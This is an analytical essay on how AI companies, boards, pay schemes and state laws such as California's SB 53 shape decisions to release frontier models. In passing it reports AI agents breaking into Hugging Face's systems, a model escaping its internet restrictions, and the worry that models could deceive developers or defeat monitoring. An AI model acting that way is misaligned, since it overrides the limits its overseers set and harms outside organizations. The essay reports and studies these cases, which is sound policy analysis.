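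Anthropic said at the time that its safety policy did not require this restriction. The policy's main thresholds concerned biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research, not hacking, so the company was using its own judgment about a danger that its formal rules covered poorly.

Outside evidence partly supports that judgment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence was less clear that the model had become much more useful for finding flaws in practice. For a public release, the ability to exploit known flaws is more worrying, since many organizations take months to install fixes.

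Commercial interest may have made the decision easier. A model too dangerous to sell to everyone gets a lot of attention, and the selected organizations included potential large customers. Anthropic also had a lead of several months, so it risked losing less business by waiting. The amount that came from rivalry, 70 in the earlier example, was probably much smaller here. But a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to turn away all other buyers.

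The restriction lasted about two months in its original form. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company had filed confidentially for its stock market listing on June 1, according to thesythesis.ai. The filing alone cannot explain the release, since Anthropic could hardly have built the model and its safeguards in eight days, though the timing suggests a link.

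The best explanation for both decisions is that Anthropic judged the danger serious, could tolerate a short delay, and released a similar model when it thought it had adequate safeguards. Customers outside the program had to wait, including some defenders who needed the same tools as the selected organizations. The episode shows that Anthropic will restrict a model when it is ahead, but tells us much less about what it would do if a rival were already selling an equally powerful one.

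### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that safety may cost them money. The company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if this hurts shareholder value in the near term, according to NDTV Profit. The Straits Times quotes a stronger warning that decisions may conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests". These warnings should make it harder for shareholders to complain later that a delay surprised them. They do not commit Anthropic to any delay, and companies list many risks in a prospectus that they do not intend to take.

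Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It mentions existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, only briefly. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but the other parts of Amodei's proposal for slowing AI development would have to apply across the industry.

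This is consistent with the February change to the safety policy and with the company's business plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep training and using models internally, even while it holds back a public release.

Anthropic has also made spending commitments that only much higher sales can cover, though it is growing fast and will not pay everything at once. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the larger figure equals about 12 years of revenue at that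 rate.

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It could therefore survive holding back a model for several months, even if its revenue suffered. A pause long enough for rivals to take its customers would be harder to survive, because Anthropic would still owe its computing bills after losing the revenue meant to pay them.

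## Pay, equity and dissent inside the companies

A board can also influence executives without overruling them, by changing what it pays them for. Microsoft's directors did this in 2024 after a run of security failures. The case concerns cybersecurity rather than AI model releases, but it is the best-documented attempt by a large AI company to pay its leaders for preventing harm.

### Why Microsoft tied pay to security

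In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and accessed the accounts of US government officials. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had accessed some of its top executives' email, according to NBC Los Angeles. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the Chinese attack, reported that April that customers would benefit if Microsoft's chief executive and directors focused directly on the company's security culture.

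Microsoft announced on May 3 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on security. The directors settled the details on June 12, the day before the company's president, Brad Smith, testified to a congressional committee. Under the rules set out in *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity from July 1. All other employees would discuss their security work with a manager twice a year, in reviews that affect their pay.

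The panel could not fine Microsoft or order it to do anything. It published an embarrassing investigation that led the company to change its pay rules, and the hearing gave the directors a deadline.

### How much money depended on it

Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) gives the first year's figures. They imply this breakdown of the target pay of Satya Nadella, the chief executive:

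| Part of target pay | Amount | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Bonus for financial results | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Bonus for security | $0.75 million | Directors' assessment |
| Bonus for products, customers and culture | $1.5 million | Directors' assessment |
| Stock | $50 million | Revenue growth, adjusted for shareholders' returns |

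Security therefore determined 1.25% of Nadella's target pay. Revenue from the Xbox games business had a 15% weight in the stock award, so it determined roughly ten times as much. His pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, which *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to weaker Xbox revenue.

Microsoft's directors gave Satya Nadella a security score of 140%, out of a possible 200%, which earned him $1.05 million. GeekWire reported that his total pay that year was more than $96 million, so a score of zero would have cost him about 1% of it.

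He had taken a much larger cut a year earlier, before the formula existed. He asked the board to reduce his bonus to reflect his personal accountability for security, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million. The reduction was more than three times the most he could later earn for security. Even so, Fortune (2024) found that his overall package had grown by more than $30 million. Cybersecurity Dive put the total at over $79 million, including about $71 million in stock.

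### What the bonus achieved

Smith promised that the directors would use numerical measures as well as their own judgment, and that an outside party would give them an independent assessment. The published reasons for Nadella's 140% mostly describe work done. Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security, made progress in six areas, and helped more than 700 rural hospitals. The reasons do not compare the number or severity of breaches with the year before.

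In July 2025, three weeks after that financial year ended, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software and broke into hundreds of organizations, including US government agencies. Microsoft had issued a patch earlier that month, but it did not fully fix the flaws. Nobody knows how many other attacks the engineers prevented, so one attack cannot show that the bonus failed. The directors lacked the same information when they scored Nadella.

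The case that comes closest to a changed release is Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of a user's screen so that AI can search them. Microsoft postponed its general release on the day Smith testified, and released it in April 2025. The new bonus rules had not yet taken effect at the time of the postponement. Security researchers had shown that other software could read the saved data, and their criticism is enough to explain the delay.

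### Rewarding work that is hard to measure

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains why a safety bonus can do so little. Suppose an employee divides effort between speed, t₁, and safety, t₂. The company pays α₁ for each unit of measured speed and α₂ for each unit of measured safety. The employee's cost, C, depends only on total effort, so the employee chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

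α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

If α₁ is larger than α₂, the employee earns more for the same effort by moving an hour from safety to speed, so they spend every hour on speed. They work on both only if α₁ = α₂. If the company cannot measure safety at all, α₂ is zero, and even a small reward for speed leads the employee to put no effort into safety. The best contract may then be a fixed salary, as long as people do some work without a bonus.

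The company could try to raise α₂, the reward rate for safety, to match α₁, the rate for speed. But when safety is measured poorly, pay depends on luck, and employees want compensation for that risk. In the model this costs the company ½rα₂²σ₂², where r is the employee's risk aversion and σ₂² is the variance of the error in measuring safety. If the typical error is three times as large for safety as for speed, the same reward rate costs nine times as much in compensation for risk. It is often cheaper to weaken the reward for speed instead.

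The all-or-nothing result holds only if the employee doesn't care which task to do. Many safety researchers care a great deal, and some would do the work for much less money. But a strong reward for the measurable task can badly distort what employees do. After the American bank Wells Fargo set aggressive sales targets for its branch staff, they opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized.

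### An executive's choice in numbers

A hypothetical executive owns $100 million of the company's shares. Releasing a model early would raise the share price by 2%, a gain of $2 million, but the executive would lose a $200,000 safety bonus. A serious accident would halve the value of the shares and cost the executive $50 million. If an accident happened, the company could also claw back pay, or demand the return of money it had already paid.

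| Chance of an accident that waiting would prevent | Expected loss on shares | Net gain from releasing early | Clawback needed to make waiting pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | $1.3 million | Over $130 million |
| 3% | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | Over $10 million |
| 5% | $2.5 million | −$0.7 million | None |

At 5%, the shares alone are enough to make the executive wait. At 3%, a clawback of plausible size changes the decision, although it would have to be twice as large if the company enforced it only half the time. At 1%, the clawback would have to exceed everything the executive owned after the accident. In the first section's example, waiting was already better for society at 1%, because most of the harm fell on outsiders.

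The shares deter the executive only if the executive still holds them when the accident happens. An executive who could sell straight after the release would gain $1.8 million whatever the risk, and the clawback needed at a 3% risk would rise from $10 million to $60 million. A smaller shareholding would also help. With $10 million of shares and a 1% risk, the executive's expected gain from an early release is $150,000, so the same $200,000 bonus is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

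### What happened at banks

Banks have more experience than AI companies with pay that rewards short-term profits before the losses appear. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) found that from 2000 to 2008, the top five executives received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers from cash bonuses and share sales, even though both firms collapsed in 2008.

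Kolasinski and Yang's *Managerial Myopia and the Mortgage Meltdown* (2018) compared financial firms by how soon chief executives' contracts let them sell shares and exercise options. Firms whose chief executives could cash out sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages, were more likely to fall into financial distress, and paid more in fines and settlements for subprime fraud. These findings support making executives hold their shares longer.

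But *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011), a study of nearly 100 American banks, found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests. Some of those banks did worse. The chief executives mostly kept their shares and lost an average of about $30 million each. They either misjudged the risk or took a gamble that looked good for shareholders, who do not bear all of a bank's losses.

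Pay that resembles a loan to the bank, such as a pension or deferred cash, may work better. A chief executive who is owed this money gains nothing extra if a gamble succeeds, but can lose it if the bank fails. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance During the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) examined 371 bank holding companies and found that those whose chief executives had more of this pay relative to their shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better in the crisis. None of these studies assigned pay at random, so banks that were already cautious may have chosen pay that discourages risk.

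There is less evidence on clawbacks. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or recovered about $69 million from its former chief executive and $67 million from the former head of its retail bank. The board acted only after regulators fined the bank in 2016, years after the abuses began.

For AI companies, the lesson about early share sales applies best, since a model's dangers may appear long after its release has raised the share price. Clawbacks apply less well. A bank can usually tell which loans lost it money, but an AI developer may never learn that its model was used in an attack, and a disaster could leave no functioning company to recover the pay. A clawback's terms may also exclude bad judgment. Microsoft can recover executives' pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, but not after an honest but terrible decision to release a product.

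### Founders who promise to give their shares away

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to disclose any rule tying executives' pay to the safety of their AI models. Anthropic paid Dario Amodei nearly $18 million in 2025 and his sister Daniela $16.4 million, and The Straits Times reports that his pay came largely in stock and options. Ordinary staff at these companies also hold equity, and in 2023 the prospect of selling theirs gave OpenAI employees a reason to turn against the board.

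Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity in the company to charity. In the invented example, a pledge of that size would cut the executive's holding from $100 million to $20 million. The expected gain from an early release, at a 1% risk, would fall from $1.5 million to $300,000, which is still more than the $200,000 bonus.

If Anthropic is worth the $1.5 trillion expected before its listing and almost all of that is Class A stock, each founder's 3.2% is worth about $48 billion. A 1% rise in the share price would add $480 million, of which the founder would keep $96 million and give away $384 million under the pledge. The pledge weakens the personal financial motive for wanting a high share price, but a founder with charitable goals may also want one in order to give more, much as the OpenAI Foundation's stake gives it a reason to want OpenAI's value to rise.

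Founders who sell too many of their own shares can also lose their place in the company that controls the special voting share. This has some of the benefits of deferred pay, because it discourages them from cashing out before a model's dangers appear, but it doesn't make them bear losses suffered by people outside Anthropic.

### What OpenAI's staff could lose by speaking

Until May 2024, OpenAI used equity to keep former employees quiet. Piper's *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* (2024) revealed that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, or risk losing equity that had already vested. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

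Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the terms, and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. His signature was on documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within a week of the report, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

OpenAI's terms gave people who had just left a reason to say nothing, which worked against the board as well as the public. Directors who depend on management for information could have learned a lot from those people. Dissent is less risky now that OpenAI has dropped the terms and state laws protect some whistleblowers, but dropping the terms did not change any known decision about a model.

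### Two resignations in 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

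Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Giving up that stock makes his warning more credible. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about what the company would do as the race intensified, so his resignation is weak evidence that any particular release was reckless.

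Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and that the company did not yet have a plan for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, although he considered the risk from current models low. He largely agreed with Coxon about the risk but, unlike Coxon, stayed at Anthropic.

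David Robinson left OpenAI about three weeks later, after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding the problems and then improving the safeguards, arguing that this guarantees some failures, which get worse as models become more capable. He thought an extra rule would not be enough because the fault lay in a culture of "unimpeded optimism". Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

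OpenAI had some basis for saying so, because it had just paused its most advanced training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The dates also make it unlikely that either resignation caused a deployment decision. Anthropic had paused some training by September 2, before Coxon left. OpenAI's September pause began 12 days after his post, but on the same day that a model escaped its internet restrictions. Robinson's essay appeared after OpenAI had decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

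### Whether cautious employees should leave

On October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A common objection is that the people most likely to follow this advice are those a company most needs when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose six of the ten people on a review panel would delay a model. If two of the six resign and the company replaces them with people who are comfortable with its plans, the panel votes six to four for release.

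The effect of leaving depends on the job. Coxon helped build more capable models, so his departure slowed Anthropic's work if it had any effect. Robinson told the public what OpenAI's tests had found, and a less careful successor could leave the public worse informed. Bengio's advice therefore seems better suited to people who build more powerful models than to people who can delay them, unless the company is ignoring its safety staff anyway.

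People who leave can also have more influence later. Paul Christiano returned to OpenAI with a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2020, partly to pursue their own vision of AI safety, and built its closest rival. Anthropic has published a great deal of safety research, but its competition also gives OpenAI more to lose by delaying a release.

A threat by many employees to leave is more powerful than one resignation, as OpenAI's directors learned from the 2023 staff letter. Employees may now be able to apply similar pressure for caution. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its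 new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

Neither company announced that it had withheld a model because staff objected. The employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that doing so would not make the models safe.

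## California's frontier AI law and the states that followed

Since January 1, 2026, California has protected some employees of AI companies who warn the state that a model is dangerous. The protection is part of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, he called it a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois now have similar laws. SB 53 is binding, but each large developer writes most of the rules it must follow.

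### What a developer has to do

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

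The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

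| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Yearly review; changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger |
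| Send that office summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| Let risk staff raise concerns anonymously | Large developers | Monthly updates to the employee, quarterly reports to directors |

A framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, internal use and the security of unreleased models. SB 53 sets no thresholds of its own and does not specify which safeguards are enough, but a company that breaks its published framework violates the law.

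SB 53 does not license models or forbid any release. A company can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so California gets no advance notice. The law's penalty section provides for fines but not for an order to withdraw a model. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older state laws rather than SB 53.

SB 53 can still affect a release by holding a company to its own promises. OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, so releasing such a model would break the law. However, OpenAI decides which levels are acceptable.

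The duty to report critical safety incidents covers only four kinds. Three require actual harm, usually death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a developer's test designed to provoke it does not count.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if it met the fourth definition, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived anyone. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to models in training or testing that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, which is roughly what its own agents had done a month earlier.

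### Protection for employees who report a danger

The whistleblower rules, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It also may not use a contract to prevent them from making these reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

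The rules would have done little to protect Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic rather than assessing their risks. He also made his warning public, and SB 53 does not protect public warnings. Other California law protects employees outside the risk teams who report violations, but only if they report to an authority rather than on social media.

The anonymous internal channel may matter more for release decisions. A large developer must share reports made through it with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a director accused in a report need not see it. This gives directors some information that management has not selected, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2022. But if the developer shares reports only quarterly, directors could easily receive one after the release it concerns.

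### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first tried to pass a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that SB 53 also lacks the earlier bill's larger penalties and its duties to prevent misuse by others. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after the technology industry objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

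Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis from the California Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and kept companies' assessments of internal use confidential. Another amendment excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the changes to industry lobbying. The veto probably mattered too, because Wiener needed a bill that the same governor would sign. Anthropic supported this bill.

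### A fine worth ten minutes of revenue

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Members of the public cannot sue over a violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), but an employee who suffers retaliation can.

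Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, or about $95,000 a minute. At that rate, the largest fine for one violation equals ten and a half minutes of revenue. The $10 million fine in the earlier version of the bill would have equaled an hour and three-quarters.

Repeated violations would cost more, but SB 53 does not specify whether a breach that lasts for weeks counts as one violation or as a new violation each day. If a court counted every day, a year-long breach could cost up to $365 million, less than three days' revenue.

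A company can gain much more from an early release than it would lose to the fine. If releasing a model a week early raised OpenAI's revenue by 1% for that week, the company would gain nearly $10 million, almost ten times the maximum fine. The fine alone would not make a company with that much to gain wait.

The fine may still matter because a violation could hurt a company in other ways. To collect the fine, the attorney general has to investigate, and a lawsuit could make internal messages and test results public, as *Musk v. Altman* did. Banks and governments may hesitate to buy from a company that broke its own safety rules. A company preparing to list its shares would have to explain a serious case to investors, and someone harmed by a model could cite the violation as evidence of carelessness. Any of these consequences could cost far more than $1 million, but most depend on the state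 bringing a case. California had announced no fine under SB 53 by early December 2026, and the law is not known to have stopped or delayed a release.

### The framework OpenAI wrote for the law

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under SB 53, so California can most clearly enforce the promises made there. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "watered-down".

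| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | The same, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
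| Model reaches the most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Internal use | Requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use of models with High cyber capability | Applies "in some cases", to risks from models that get around oversight |
| Outside experts | Work with OpenAI on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
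| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, capability levels and safeguards | Gives recommendations "as available and appropriate" |

The most important difference is that only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the top level of cyber capability, which both documents define in almost the same words. The newer document allows OpenAI to approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. A lawyer could argue that this implies a halt when the risk is not acceptable, but that argument would be a weak basis for a fine.

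The document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, using SB 53's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and it covers more kinds of danger. The critics are therefore less convincing when they describe the whole document as narrower. At least on paper, the law made OpenAI plan for harms that its own policy had set aside.

OpenAI's document may fall short of SB 53 on internal use. The law requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's document covers internal models only for that one example, and only in some cases. It does not clearly cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to help design a weapon.

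The Preparedness Framework still has some legal force. SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it had followed this older policy, the attorney general could seek a fine for the statement, unless OpenAI had made it reasonably and in good faith.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

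On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had skipped safeguards its policy required for such a model, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework, and the group argued that SB 53 made the commitments in the Preparedness Framework binding.

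The dispute is about how to read one table in that policy. For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model working against its developer's intentions. The only condition is "large-scale internal deployment". According to the next column, which describes the risks, such a model could defeat OpenAI's monitoring if it also had long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

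OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

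Both readings have some support. Elsewhere, the policy mentions a report on misalignment safeguards under the heading of long-range autonomy, which fits OpenAI's account. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. It appeared ten months before the release, when nobody had a reason to prefer either reading.

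The evidence on the model's autonomy is also mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and US government testers found that it was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But it solved none of the problems in an outside firm's test of multistage attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had used substitutes. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would have been inadequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

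OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company treated uncertainty inconsistently. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It could not reliably measure the model's autonomy either, but assumed that the model fell short. Its caution about cybersecurity led to safeguards on customers' use, while the same caution about autonomy would have required better protection inside OpenAI before staff could use the model widely.

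OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and OpenAI is not known to have changed anything about the release.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*). The attack does not settle the February allegation, because it involved newer models. Johnston also pointed to another vague phrase in OpenAI's policy. One test for the Critical level refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those in the Hugging Face attack were severe enough.

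### The advantage of a vague promise

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to stop a test within an hour of a serious alarm, while a second promises to respond "as appropriate". Both then take three hours to act. The attorney general can fine the first developer for missing its deadline but would struggle to fine the second for the same delay. At the next yearly review, the first developer's lawyers will suggest adopting the second's vaguer wording.

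SB 53 does a little to discourage this. A company has to address all ten subjects. If it weakens its framework, it must publish the new version with its reasons, which gives critics a chance to object. The attorney general could also argue that an empty framework does not comply with the law. But a company can be vague from the start, and no agency has to approve a framework before the company uses it.

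*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's general approach as a way to gather evidence so that legislators can write better rules later. The law lets companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then verify what the companies claim. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, so if they turn out vague, the state can ask for more detail without giving up on the approach.

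This is a good argument against writing precise technical rules too early. If legislators had fixed a list of dangerous capabilities in 2025, they would probably have had to revise it within a year. The argument is weaker on verification, because California can't yet verify much. The report concludes that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Until it has them, officials will mostly rely on what companies choose to write down.

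The public will learn even less. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out many details to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

### New York's deadlines and Illinois's audits

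The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue. The shorter deadline would help officials respond to an ongoing attack, but only once the company had recognized the incident, which took OpenAI a week in the Hugging Face case.

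Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. In California, a violation becomes known mainly if the company discloses it, an employee reports it, or a group like the Midas Project spots a discrepancy in a published document. An external auditor could find out much more. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, an auditor with access could have checked how widely OpenAI's staff used the model and how closely the company monitored them.

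A compliance audit can still be too easy to pass. If the auditor only compares a company's conduct with its own framework, a developer that promised little will do well.

Developers that sell nationwide will probably adopt the strictest state's rule on each point, since running a separate safety program for each state would make little sense. If they all do, complying will not put any of them at a competitive disadvantage to the others.

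### California's next steps

Newsom has also signed two California laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organizations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Random Lengths News reports that he ordered state agencies to speed up work on both. As the news report describes them, the laws establish who can audit a model but do not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

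On November 18, 2026, Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts that would go much further. The experts include Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law, in force | Makes large developers publish and follow their own frameworks |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; agencies are putting them into effect | Set up and register independent auditors |
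| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | Adds a faster deadline for incident reports |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Law, with audits from 2028 | Requires a yearly outside check on compliance |
| State safety standards | Proposal | Set a minimum for all AI companies, with independent testing from training to deployment |
| Emergency shutdown | Proposal | Lets the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately |
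| Limits on AI-led AI development | Proposal | Let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input |

State standards would address vague promises most directly, because companies could no longer set their own minimums. They would also require California to decide what counts as safe enough, a decision SB 53 left to the companies.

The shutdown power would let an official stop a model that is already running, which SB 53 does not allow. It would work only if the official knew about the danger in time, and it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models only after the attack was over, so a shutdown order would have come too late. The experts also want broader incident reporting and tested procedures for containing a model, which would probably have helped more.

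A cap on AI-led development would affect decisions that companies make long before a release. It could also hurt their businesses more than any other proposal, especially Anthropic's, whose business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. If the cap applied only in California, developers there would fall behind companies elsewhere and would have a strong reason to fight it or move the work. Regulators would also have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

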